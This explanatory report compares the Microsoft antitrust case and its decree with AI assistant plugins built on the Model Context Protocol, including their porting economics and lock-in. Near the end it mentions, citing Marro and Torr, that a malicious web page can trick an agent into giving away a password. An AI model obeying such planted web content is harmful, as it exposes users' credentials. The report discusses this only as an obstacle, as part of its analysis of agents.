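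Microsoft pressured Apple by threatening to cancel Office for the Mac. In 1997 Apple was struggling, and 90% of Mac owners who used a suite of office programs used Microsoft's. If Microsoft had stopped making Mac Office, other developers would probably have concluded that the Mac was finished. Gates called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation. Within a month Microsoft had agreed to keep updating Mac Office for at least five years, and Apple had agreed to make Internet Explorer its default browser. Apple's market was small, but without it Navigator was less useful to developers who wanted to reach several kinds of computer at once.

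Microsoft's own Java virtual machine ran programs faster than Sun's, so the judges found it lawful even though the two were incompatible. But they found it illegal for Microsoft to deceive developers about its Java tools. Microsoft let developers believe that the tools produced programs for any computer, when some of the commands worked only on Windows. Developers who had chosen Java for its portability were writing Windows programs without knowing it. Microsoft described its goal in one document as "Kill cross-platform Java". Microsoft also pressured Intel, which was building a fast virtual machine that met Sun's standards. Gates offered to drop his support for a technology from Intel's competitor AMD if Intel would back off from its Java work, and Intel gave in in 1997.

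### The claims that failed

The D.C. Circuit reversed Jackson's ruling on the browser market because the governments had never properly defined such a market or shown that barriers protected it. A barrier could arise if website owners designed their pages only for the leading browser, giving users a reason to stay with it. But the governments had no evidence on what it cost to adapt a website to a second browser, and they had not shown that people were any more reluctant to change browsers than brands of cereal. The judges wrote that simply "invoking the phrase 'network effects'" was not enough. Anyone who claims that plugins protect an AI assistant would likely face the same demand for evidence.

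The tying claim failed for a different reason. A company ties two products when it makes customers take one in order to get the other. Jackson had applied a strict rule under which some ties are illegal whatever their benefits. Part of that rule is a test of whether customers want the two products separately. The appeals judges thought this test was backward-looking when a company built a new function into its software. Until somebody puts a spell checker into a word processor, for instance, people who want one have to get it separately, so the test could lead courts to condemn useful combinations because they were new. The judges sent the claim back for a trial that would weigh harms against benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the governments chose not to pursue it, so the courts never decided whether the bundle was an illegal tie.

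### Protecting a threat that is not yet a competitor

Microsoft thought the governments' case was contradictory. They had excluded middleware from the operating system market because nobody could use it in place of Windows, yet they accused Microsoft of protecting its monopoly against middleware.

The D.C. Circuit saw no contradiction, because market definition and illegality concern different time frames. A court defines a market by asking what customers could switch to soon enough to limit today's prices, and Jackson had found that middleware would need several years to reach that point. When a court decides whether conduct is illegal, it can also consider what might compete later. The judges called Navigator and Java "nascent" threats and held that the Sherman Act protects such threats as well as established rivals.

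Microsoft then argued that nobody had proved its conduct made any difference. Jackson had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had left them alone. The appeals judges did not require such proof. They found it enough that suppressing nascent threats is the kind of conduct that can reasonably be expected to help keep a monopoly in place, and that Navigator and Java were such threats at the time. Microsoft's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a company like Netscape could within a year become "clearly a potentially lethal competitor to Windows".

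The judges admitted that this test was "rather edentulous", or toothless, but the alternative would have been worse. Suppose a monopolist crushes ten young companies, each with an independent 10% chance of breaking the monopoly. The chance that at least one would have succeeded is about 65%. But if a court had to find that a particular company would probably have succeeded, the monopolist would win all ten cases. It would also have a reason to act as early as possible, while the evidence was weakest.

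The judges wanted clearer evidence that the illegal conduct had preserved the monopoly before Microsoft could be broken up. This was reasonable, because splitting a company is drastic and the results are hard to predict. But the earlier a monopolist crushes a rival, the harder it is to show what the rival would have become, and the weaker the case for a remedy that undoes the harm. In practice, the ruling pointed the new judge toward rules for Microsoft's future conduct.

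### What the decree required

The Justice Department's goal at the time of the November 2002 decree, as quoted by Katz and Rogerson, was to restore the competitive threat that middleware had once posed. The decree did not aim to end the Windows monopoly. Judge Kollar-Kotelly reasoned that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but had not illegally acquired it, so she should stop the illegal maintenance and leave the monopoly alone.

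The judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let PC makers put icons for rival middleware on the desktop, have it start automatically where Microsoft's own product would have, and offer a choice of operating systems when the machine started. Microsoft could not retaliate against a PC maker for doing any of this. It had to license Windows to the largest PC makers on uniform terms with a published price list, which made it harder to punish one of them quietly with a higher price. It usually had to give these companies written reasons and at least 30 days to fix the problem before canceling a license.

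PC makers and users could also hide Internet Explorer and choose another browser as the default. Windows could not prompt users to undo the PC maker's arrangement of icons until 14 days after the machine first started. But these clauses covered only access to the browser, so Microsoft did not have to remove the browser's code from Windows, although the appeals court had condemned the way Microsoft mixed the two.

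Other clauses dealt with the contracts. Microsoft could no longer reward companies for using or promoting its platform software exclusively, or trade a place on the desktop for a promise to avoid rival middleware. It could not retaliate against software or hardware makers that supported competing products. These rules had exceptions, including one for genuine joint ventures.

Microsoft also had to disclose the Windows APIs that its own middleware used, so that a rival browser could call the same functions as Internet Explorer. A separate clause required Microsoft to license, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, the communications protocols that Windows PCs used to exchange data with its servers. This was meant to let other companies' servers, such as an office file server, work as well with Windows PCs as Microsoft's did.

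Both clauses applied only to products that worked with Windows. Neither gave the maker of a rival operating system the right to copy the Windows APIs so that its system could run Windows programs. The decree therefore did not itself lower the cost of moving existing applications, and relied on middleware to lower it over time.

Microsoft could withhold technical details if disclosing them would compromise the security of particular installations of anti-piracy, anti-virus, encryption and similar systems. It could also screen companies that wanted APIs related to such systems, for example by requiring a real business need. eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Away With One* challenged readers to find an API that had no connection with any of these functions. This criticism was fair about the screening clause, which covered anything "related to" several kinds of security system, but less fair about the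 right to refuse disclosure, which applied only where disclosure would compromise security.

Only the Justice Department and the states could enforce the judgment. They could inspect Microsoft's source code and records and interview its staff, and a committee of three software experts helped them. A company that thought Microsoft was violating the judgment had to persuade the governments to act, though it could still bring its own antitrust suit.

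The main provisions were due to end after five years, but Microsoft had been slow to provide the technical information for the protocol clause, and the parties had already agreed to keep that clause in force until November 2009. Several states wanted nearly all the rest to run until 2012. The Justice Department objected that companies would be less willing to settle if the government could later prolong the terms. Katz and Rogerson noted, on the other hand, that a company could gain by delaying compliance until a decree ran out. Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the other provisions to November 2009 so that they could operate alongside the protocol clause for a while. After a further extension, the decree expired in May 2011.

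### Had the web removed the barrier by 2009?

The dispute over the extension raised the question of whether the applications barrier still existed. Marco Iansiti and Greg Richards argued in 2009 that the web had greatly weakened it. Iansiti had made many of the same points as an expert for Microsoft, which wanted the decree to end. People were spending more of their computer time on social networks, Wikipedia and online media, and could write documents and edit spreadsheets in a browser with Google's new office programs. All of this worked on any operating system with a suitable browser, so on this view the threat that Microsoft had tried to stop in the 1990s had arrived.

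Katz and Rogerson agreed that this was the right thing to look at but doubted that the barrier had gone. Their first objection was that new programs were moving to the web but old ones were not. Iansiti and Richards had cited a Gartner forecast that programs independent of the operating system would outnumber those that depended on it by 2011, but the forecast came from a report titled *Why the Client OS Matters Well Beyond 2011*. One of its authors estimated elsewhere that 70% to 80% of a typical large organization's applications still needed Windows, and that some were 10 to 15 years old.

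An organization that runs 75% of its programs on Windows and 25% on the web cannot give up Windows unless it replaces the 75%. The share of new programs that run in a browser can therefore rise for years before such an organization can leave Windows. Katz and Rogerson saw a second chicken-and-egg problem. A developer might move an old program to the web to reach users of other operating systems, but there were few such users while nearly everyone used Windows. Katz and Rogerson expected developers to move old programs only if the web offered another benefit, such as lower costs or new features.

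Their second objection was that Microsoft owned the leading middleware, Internet Explorer, which had about 80% of browser use. Firefox, an independent browser, had about 15%. If developers wrote for Internet Explorer alone, Microsoft could make it run only on Windows or start charging for it. The barrier would then move from the operating system to the browser. Many web programs relied on add-ons such as Adobe's Flash Player instead of the browser's own APIs. This might weaken Microsoft's control, but Katz and Rogerson thought nobody had yet collected the facts to show that it did.

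They did not try to measure the barrier themselves, but argued that the evidence did not show it had disappeared. For PCs in 2009 they were probably right. Windows still had more than 90% of the market, and old business programs gave customers a reason to stay. Iansiti and Richards were right about the direction of change, but the web's growth did not yet let a company do without Windows.

Katz and Rogerson also suggested watching for widely used middleware that Microsoft did not control, software that let Windows programs run reliably on other systems, and new devices that took over the work of PCs. They named smart TVs and game consoles as examples of such devices, but considered them "more of a hope for the future" than a current threat. They did not mention phones, although Apple had been selling the iPhone since 2007.

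### What happened next

Phones got around the barrier because they did not need Windows applications. A program written for a large screen, a keyboard and a mouse was little use on a small touchscreen, so the enormous stock of Windows software gave Microsoft hardly any advantage on phones. People also bought phones in addition to their PCs, so a new phone system could attract tens of millions of users, and developers to serve them, before anyone had to decide whether to give up Windows. In the porting model, Apple and Google gained enough phone users to pass the threshold without taking any from Microsoft.

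The barrier later worked against Microsoft. When the company launched Windows Phone in 2010, Apple's iPhone and Google's Android already had the users and the apps. Microsoft paid some developers to write for its system, but many popular apps arrived late or not at all, and Microsoft abandoned the product within a decade. Windows Phone had other problems, including a late start and few committed manufacturers. Still, a very rich company with decades of experience courting developers could not establish a third phone platform, which suggests that the barrier Jackson described is not unique to Windows.

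On PCs the change came through the browser, as the government's theory had predicted, though about a decade late. Google released Chrome in 2008, and it overtook Internet Explorer within about four years. Much of the software people use at work, including versions of Microsoft's Office programs, now runs in a browser. Chrome is the leading middleware, but its dominance has not simply moved the barrier to Google. Rival browsers can run almost everything that developers write for Chrome, because most websites follow common standards and Google publishes the browser's core code, which Microsoft used to rebuild its own browser.

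Running Windows programs on other operating systems has also become easier. In 2018 Valve, which owns a large online store for PC games, released software that runs many Windows games on Linux, and it later built a handheld console that uses this software. Windows still runs most of the world's desktop and laptop computers, and specialized business programs, some games and habit keep many people on it. The barrier is lower than it was in 1999, and it protects a product that matters less, since many people now do much of their computing on a phone.

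### How much did the decree help?

The best argument for the decree is that Microsoft might otherwise have treated Chrome as it had treated Navigator. Google released Chrome while the decree was in force. When Sony began installing it on new PCs in 2009, Microsoft could not legally punish Sony or buy exclusive promotion from other manufacturers. Microsoft may also have held back in ways that left no record, because its managers knew that officials were reading its contracts, but this is difficult to test.

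Other explanations seem at least as strong. By 2008 many people had fast internet connections and could download a browser in a minute or so, which made deals with PC makers and internet providers less important than in 1998. Google could advertise Chrome on the world's most popular search page, an advantage Netscape never had. Microsoft's separate commitments to the European Commission required it to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of browsers from 2010. Phones did the most to reduce Microsoft's power, and their success owed little to rules about the Windows desktop.

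Katz and Rogerson described three possible explanations for the lack of change up to 2009. The decree may have worked, and Windows kept winning because it was better. Netscape may have been a rare opportunity that no decree could bring back. Or the theory may have been wrong, since browsers were everywhere and no new operating system had broken through. Later events count against the third explanation, because web programs did make it easier to leave Windows once there were enough good ones. The same events fit the second explanation fairly well, because a threat as serious as the one Microsoft had faced in 1995 emerged only with new companies, faster connections and a new kind of device.

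The decree was therefore probably useful but not decisive. It protected the next challenger and did nothing for Netscape, whose browser had already lost most of its users when the decree took effect. Katz and Rogerson thought that if threats like Netscape are rare, private suits for damages matter more, because a company that only has to stop its illegal conduct has little reason not to try it. AOL, which had bought Netscape, sued, and Microsoft settled in 2003 for $750 million, a small fraction of what Windows earned in a year.

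## How do outside services plug into an AI assistant?

Many AI assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how assistants and services exchange messages. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, released it in November 2024. A restaurant-booking firm can write one connection and offer it to ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants, whereas a software firm that wrote for the Windows APIs in 1999 had to redo much of the work for the Mac.

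### Booking a table

Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for four on Friday evening. The booking firm has already set up an MCP server, a program on its own computers that handles requests from assistants. The server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. One tool might search for free tables by city, date and party size, and another might make the booking.

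The user installs the firm's plugin once and signs in to the firm's service if it requires an account. The assistant's software can then fetch the list of tools and give it to the model along with the user's message. The model uses the tools' descriptions to determine whether any would help. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they are relevant, but users can also choose one by typing its name after an @ sign.

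The model writes a structured request with the name of the search tool, the city, the date and the number of people, and the assistant's software sends it to the server. The server checks the booking firm's database and returns the available restaurant tables. The model reads the result and either answers the user or writes another request.

Making the booking is riskier than searching because it commits the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that before an action like this, ChatGPT may show a card that describes it and lets the user allow or decline it. Companies that use ChatGPT can set stricter rules. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate settings for who may use a plugin, what it may do and when ChatGPT has to ask for approval. Administrators can also decide in advance how to handle new tools that a service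 adds, for example by accepting those that only read information and blocking those that change it.

The booking firm can also send back an interactive panel, such as a seating plan, through an extension of the standard called MCP Apps. The panel is a small web page that the assistant displays inside the conversation. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* notes that the page runs in a sandboxed frame, isolated from the rest of the assistant. If the user clicks on the table by the window, the click goes first to the assistant, which passes it through the model. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) presents this as a way to keep the model updated on what the user is doing. This routing also places the assistant between the booking firm and its customer, even inside the firm's own panel.

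An assistant can sometimes operate a firm's website in a browser, as a person would, instead of using a plugin. This works even if the firm has done nothing to support MCP, but it can be slow. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, tested OpenAI's always-on agents, called Dots, and found that their edits to Google Docs "practically crawl in" when made through a browser.

MCP does not determine which booking firm gets the customer. If the user has installed two booking plugins, the model has to choose between them. If the user has none, the assistant's maker decides whether to suggest one and which one to suggest.

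### OpenAI's earlier attempts

OpenAI launched the first ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, well before MCP existed. In January 2024 it opened the GPT Store for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files and sometimes a link to an outside service. OpenAI was promoting custom GPTs by the time it shut down plugins in April 2024.

The plugins had never become very popular. Raza Habib, a startup founder who met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, said Altman thought many people who believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Safety may have been another problem. Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins* says the 2023 plugins had broad access once a user installed them, whereas ChatGPT now asks before acting. Drag sells its own plugin, so it has some interest in praising the new system.

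The failure suggests a large audience did not guarantee that people would use what outside developers built. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to figures from Altman that the programmer Simon Willison noted at a later OpenAI event.

OpenAI tried again on October 6, 2025, with apps that people could use inside ChatGPT conversations and the Apps SDK, a toolkit for building them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Users Access Third-Party Apps Within ChatGPT Conversations* reported that the first apps were available to all logged-in users on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans outside the European Union. This time OpenAI built on MCP instead of its own format.

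An app directory followed in December. Ammon News reported that OpenAI also renamed its existing "connectors", which fetched data from services such as Google Drive, to "apps". Anyone can publish an MCP server without OpenAI's permission, but a firm that connects one to ChatGPT has to accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which cover how it publishes, lists and operates the app.

In July 2026 OpenAI moved the app directory into a new plugin directory, reviving a name it had dropped two years earlier. A plugin can now combine apps with "skills", which are written instructions for a task. OpenAI is also starting to retire custom GPTs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), many large customers lost the ability to create new ones on October 26, and the company directs them to plugins instead. A developer who has followed OpenAI since 2023 has had to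 adapt to several formats in under four years.

### Who runs the standard?

Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP in December 2025, when it donated the standard to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded it, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and Bloomberg.

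The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, according to its board chair (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Each of the eight top-tier members appoints one person to the committee that reviews new projects. This arrangement is much more open than Microsoft's control of the Windows APIs, but it is not independent of the industry. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all have more say than a small developer of assistants.

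The first major result was MCP Apps, which the foundation launched on January 26, 2026. An independent developer, Ido Salomon, had already found a way to send interactive panels over MCP, and OpenAI had built something similar into its Apps SDK. OpenAI and Anthropic, though close competitors, then agreed with Salomon's project on one format. By April, ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub Copilot and several other products supported it, and the Agentic AI Foundation said that developers could write a panel once and run it in all of them.

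The latest version of MCP came out on July 28, 2026. Its main change makes it easier for a service to handle large numbers of users. Previously, an assistant and a server exchanged introductory messages and then kept a session open. A booking firm with a hundred machines had to send all of a user's requests to the same machine, or give all the machines access to a shared record of the session. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any machine can handle it. Copes adds in *Stateless MCP* that assistants can also store a service's list of tools instead of fetching it each time.

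*MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes several other changes. For a slow job, a server can return a reference number that the assistant uses to collect the result later. New login checks stop attacks in which an assistant confuses one service's login system with another's. The maintainers also promised to give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. Companies that tried to copy the Windows APIs had no comparable protection against sudden changes.

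Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for building with MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year. The downloads show that developers have taken up the standard, but they are a poor measure of how many people use plugins, since automated systems can download the same kit many times. Anthropic's figures for Claude are more informative. In July 2026, Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers, which millions of people used every day.

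### What OpenAI announced in September 2026

OpenAI held its annual developer conference on September 29, 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, up from the more than 800 million the company reported at the previous year's event. Shipper thought OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to become an operating system for work, with other companies building their businesses on it.

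The most visible change was the new "plugin extensions", which let a plugin have its own icon in ChatGPT's sidebar, fill the screen, and open or edit certain kinds of file. Adobe and other companies will be able to offer their software this way, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). Some of these features go beyond the panels that ChatGPT and Claude both support, so a developer who relies on ChatGPT's sidebar would probably have to redo that part for another assistant.

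Plugins can also start a task when something happens in another service. For example, ChatGPT could draft a plan whenever a colleague adds a job to a project board. OpenAI supported this feature while it was still only a proposal for the MCP standard, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026). With over a billion users, OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the standard's committee to approve a feature, and if OpenAI's version spreads first, the committee may find it hard to choose a different one.

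ChatGPT now suggests plugins during conversations. If someone asks for a restaurant and has no booking plugin, ChatGPT might suggest one, so the suggested firm could gain a customer who never opened the plugin directory. OpenAI is also changing how it ranks plugins, and it gives a "Verified" badge to plugins from developers it has selected. Users still decide which plugins to install and approve their access, but many will probably take the first suggestion that seems good enough.

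Two other features extend ChatGPT into products that OpenAI does not own. One, which had already appeared in beta over the summer, lets people sign in to other companies' websites with a ChatGPT account, much as they can with a Google account. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* lists six initial partners, including Notion and GitLab. These partners receive the user's name, email address and profile picture, but not conversations or memory. Firerun's *Supabase Now Lets You Sign In With ChatGPT* (2026) reports that another partner, the database company Supabase, adds the ChatGPT login to existing accounts and keeps the older ways of signing in. Customers with those accounts could therefore stop using ChatGPT without losing access.

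The other feature lets Plus and Pro subscribers use the AI allowance included in their ChatGPT plan in outside apps. They can set a limit for each app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A small developer can then offer AI features without paying for all the computing behind them. The user gets no extra allowance, and the developer may still charge for its own product. In 2023, Altman reportedly thought people wanted ChatGPT inside their apps, and this feature comes close to that.

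The program is small for now. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event, reports 16 partners, and 32 in a separate marketplace where companies that have already committed to spend money with OpenAI can use some of it to buy other firms' software. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, but far fewer may use any particular plugin or partner.

In November OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, which stores a user's card so that a Dot can buy things or book a hotel, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). The user checks the seller, the items and the total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent and the seller see only a substitute card number. At launch the wallet was available only to Pro subscribers in the United States, and OpenAI warned that some websites might not accept purchases by agents. OpenAI relies on an outside company for part of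 its payment system. In June Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that checkout for ChatGPT's apps ran on Stripe.

### What the other companies offer

Claude comes closest to ChatGPT's plugin system. It reaches outside services through what Anthropic calls connectors, which can show interactive panels in the conversation. Developers get a dashboard with usage figures and errors. A company's administrators can approve a connector once for all employees, who then get access the first time they log in. Anthropic is also testing a way to connect Claude to a company's internal tools without exposing them to the public internet.

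Microsoft and Google have also adopted MCP, and CIO Dive named Copilot and Gemini among the assistants that use it. Microsoft's tools for programmers, GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code, support the shared panels. Gemini was not on the foundation's April 2026 list of products with panel support. But Google can connect Gemini to its own services, such as Gmail, Calendar and Maps, so Gemini depends less on outside developers for everyday tasks.

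Meta's competing assistant is Muse, an always-on agent that Shipper compares to OpenAI's Dots. CIO Dive named eight companies as founders or backers of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Meta was not among them, but it can still use MCP because the standard is open to everyone. Still, a booking firm that builds an MCP server today can be confident that the server and its panels will work in ChatGPT and Claude, but it would need to check whether the same is true of Gemini or Muse.

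### Which parts are shared?

A shared connection format lets a service work with a second assistant with little extra work, but it does not give that assistant's users the same suggestions, logins or ways to pay. More of these parts could become shared in time. The foundation already has working groups on identity and on purchases by agents, according to Nalley. The table shows the situation in late 2026, which affects whether plugins can protect a leading assistant.

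| Layer | What it does | Shared or controlled by one company? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection format | Lets an assistant list and call a service's tools | Shared, through MCP |
| Interface panels | Show a service's own screens in the conversation | Mostly shared, through MCP Apps; OpenAI controls ChatGPT's sidebar and file editors |
| Directory and ranking | Determine which plugins users see first | Each assistant's maker controls its own |
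| Identity | Links a user's accounts | Shared login standards for connecting a service to an assistant; OpenAI controls "Sign in with ChatGPT" |
| Payment | Lets an agent buy things for the user | OpenAI controls ChatGPT Wallet, though the user's card also works elsewhere |
| Usage allowance | Lets a subscriber use a ChatGPT plan in other products | OpenAI controls it and chooses the partners |
| Permissions | Limit what a plugin can see and do | Shared rules for granting access to an account; each assistant's maker decides when to ask the user |

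## Do plugins protect a leading assistant as applications protected Windows?

So far, plugins give a leading assistant much weaker protection than applications gave Windows. Few people seem to choose an assistant for its plugins, and a developer can support a second assistant with little extra work. But developers in some fields build for the assistant with the most users, and the leading catalogues overlap less than one would expect given how easy it is to support both. The company that runs an assistant also has a lot of control over which plugins people find and use, which may matter more than the size of the catalogue.

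### Do people choose an assistant for its plugins?

Unlike an operating system, which does very little without applications, an assistant can answer questions, write letters and program without plugins. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a report for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that ChatGPT gained 500 million weekly users in a year and reached 900 million. ChatGPT's current apps arrived only in October 2025, so most of that growth probably had other causes.

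ChatGPT's apps started slowly. After six months there were more than 300, but they were hard to find and the partner companies had limited what they could do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026). That spring, Modern Retail (2026) reported that developers had added more than 500 apps to ChatGPT in a single month. But Dimitri Ewald of Alpic, which builds apps for ChatGPT and Claude, told the publication that adoption and conversion were "pretty low" and that people didn't know the apps existed. His remark is more believable because his company would benefit from reporting strong adoption.

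These reports came out before September 2026, when ChatGPT began to suggest plugins during conversations, so usage may have risen since. The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's statement that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory every day. But someone can use a Gmail connector daily and still have picked Claude for its writing. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of its users use plugins, or whether people with several plugins are less likely to leave.

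Businesses may be different. Moore found that Claude had connectors for financial data services such as PitchBook and FactSet that ChatGPT lacked. An investment firm whose analysts depend on those services might rule out an assistant that can't connect to them, much as companies in the 1990s ruled out the Mac. In this example, plugins would help the smaller assistant.

Many people also use more than one assistant. Fortune (2026) reported a finding by the research firm Apptopia that one in five AI users used several AI apps. According to Moore, about 20% of weekly ChatGPT web users also used Gemini that week. Someone who already has both can open Gemini when ChatGPT lacks a plugin, so a difference in plugins does little to tie that person to either assistant. The other four-fifths would have to try a new assistant.

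### Do developers build for the largest assistant first?

Plugins mostly do protect a leading assistant in consumer services. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 85 apps for travel, shopping, food, health and entertainment, including Expedia, Instacart and Zillow, while Claude had almost none. ChatGPT also had far more users, so this gap fits the Windows theory.

Among professional services, by contrast, Claude had exclusive connectors for software developers and scientists as well as the financial data services, even though ChatGPT had eight times as many paying subscribers in the United States. The porting formula explains how this can happen, because it multiplies the number of users by the share who want the product. Claude is therefore the better market for any service that its subscribers are more than eight times as likely to use as ChatGPT's are. That could easily be true of a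 database for chemists, but probably not of a grocery service.

Moore expects developers to concentrate on the assistants with the most users, which would attract still more users, as on earlier platforms. That could still happen, but Claude's catalogue has grown quickly. Moore counted about 160 curated connectors and 50 community-built servers in February, and by July Anthropic reported more than 950 servers in its directory. The two counts may not use the same definition, but developers have clearly built for Claude even though it has fewer users than ChatGPT.

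### The porting calculation with a shared standard

A shared standard greatly reduces the number of connections developers have to build. If five assistants each need a custom connection to 1,000 services, that takes 5,000 connections. With MCP, each assistant and each service supports the standard once, which takes 1,005 implementations. Developers can also reuse the interface across assistants. Skybridge, a toolkit for building plugins, lets them run one server and one set of screens in ChatGPT and other assistants.

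Suppose that supporting a second assistant costs $5,000, compared with $500,000 for porting a Windows program in the earlier example. As before, each customer brings in $20 and 1% of users become customers. The developer breaks even at

$5,000 ÷ ($20 × 0.01) = 25,000 users

The rival operating system needed 2.5 million users for a developer to recover the cost of porting a program. A rival assistant with 1 million enthusiasts would bring each developer $200,000 for $5,000 of work, so developers would port without waiting to see what others did, and the rival would no longer risk staying small because nobody ports. Even a specialized plugin that appeals to one user in a thousand would recover its porting cost at 250,000 users. The rival could afford to pay for all the porting itself, since 10,000 plugins would cost $50 million to port, compared with $5 billion for the same number of Windows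 programs.

The $5,000 figure is illustrative and leaves out several costs. OpenAI's *Plugins* says that plugins have to pass a review before OpenAI publishes them, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps* reports that some developers have complained about slow approval. Corporate customers may want their own security review. Models also respond differently to the same tool description. One might search for a table on the right Friday while another picks the wrong week, so the developer has to test the plugin with each model and retest it when the model changes. The plugin also has to rank high enough for people to find it. If these raise the cost to $50,000, the developer needs 250,000 users, still only a tenth of the Windows figure.

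The share of users who become customers matters just as much. If only one user in 10,000 does, even a $5,000 port needs 2.5 million users to pay for itself, and the advantage over Windows is gone. Many plugins also earn nothing directly, and a booking the customer would have made on the firm's website anyway isn't an extra sale. So while low plugin use gives users less reason to stay with the leader, it also gives developers less reason to support a small rival.

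Gemini can clear any of these thresholds, because its web traffic was already more than a third of ChatGPT's in January 2026. The thresholds matter mainly to a new assistant that starts with almost no users.

### Can a rival get the same catalogue?

A rival that supports MCP can in principle use most of the same plugins, but Moore found only 41 in both ChatGPT's and Claude's directories in February 2026, about 11% of the combined total. Claude's users could get fewer than a fifth of ChatGPT's 220 apps.

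Under Llobet and Manove's model, ChatGPT's catalogue would help Claude only if Claude got more than five times as much value as ChatGPT from each app they share, because they share 41 of 220 apps (19%).

But counting apps equally is misleading. The shared ones included Slack, Notion, Gmail and Google Calendar, which people may use every day, while many of the rest may have hardly any users. If the 41 shared apps provided 90% of the catalogue's value, Claude would need to get only about 11% more from each to match the full catalogue. Calculating the true figure would require usage data that the companies haven't released.

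Porting costs little, so cost probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Moore's explanation is that OpenAI was aiming at mainstream consumers and Anthropic at professionals, and many developers may not have got around to a second directory yet. Exclusive contracts would be more worrying, but Moore doesn't report any.

An assistant can also list all the same services as a rival and still be less useful, because a service may give it less data. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) points out that MCP can carry only what a service chooses to expose. Meta, for example, personalizes its own chatbot with people's Facebook and Instagram history, but gives outside developers no way to fetch the full profile, even with the user's consent.

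### The case that agents dissolve the barrier

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that AI itself makes this kind of barrier hard to maintain. An agent can read the documentation of two services and write the code to connect them, which reduces weeks of engineering to a few prompts. If a service has no API, the agent can use its website instead. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best score rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

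The strongest part of the barrier was the need for thousands of other companies to support a newcomer, and a new assistant with these abilities wouldn't have to wait for them. IBM spent heavily trying to make OS/2 run newer Windows programs and failed, but an assistant that can operate a booking site can use that site from the first day.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a network's protection depends on whether agents can copy or move whatever gives it value. Templates and other digital goods are easy to copy, so having many of them offers little protection. Agents can't create hotel rooms or restaurant tables, but they can import the listings, synchronize the calendars and handle the paperwork, which makes it easy for a hotel to list on several platforms at once. On this view, a catalogue of plugins is a weak defense, since agents could rebuild much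 of it and connect to most of the rest.

Marro and Torr acknowledge serious obstacles. A malicious web page can trick an agent into giving away a password, many sites' terms of service forbid automated access, and some companies block agents. A plugin is also faster and more dependable than a browser. These problems make it harder for a newcomer to match a leader that has official connections, but for ordinary services they seem unlikely to restore a barrier comparable to the one that protected Windows.

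A bigger gap in the argument is that it applies best to the services underneath the assistant, such as a travel site that loses its hold on customers once an agent can compare it with ten others. Catalini and colleagues describe the user's agent as a new aggregator above all the old platforms. If most people use the same agent, its maker gains the hold on customers that the travel site lost. Marro and Torr themselves list lock-in to particular agent frameworks among the risks.

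### The case that the barrier moves

Open standards haven't prevented concentration in the past. Anyone can build a web browser or an email service on the internet's open protocols, yet Google came to lead in both. Moure and colleagues attribute this to better products and to the links between Google's services. They expect that once MCP has made connections easy to build, AI companies will compete in a similar way, by controlling users' data and access to it. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, think company-controlled agents will probably tighten lock-in whether today's large platforms or their challengers own them.

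#### Who picks the plugin?

Windows opened WordPerfect when a user clicked its icon, but ChatGPT can choose which service to use or suggest when a user asks for a hotel. OpenAI listed the conversation's context, patterns of app use and the user's preferences among the signals it was testing for such suggestions. Although these signals are sensible, the user can't easily check whether ChatGPT chose the best hotel service or merely the one that suited OpenAI.

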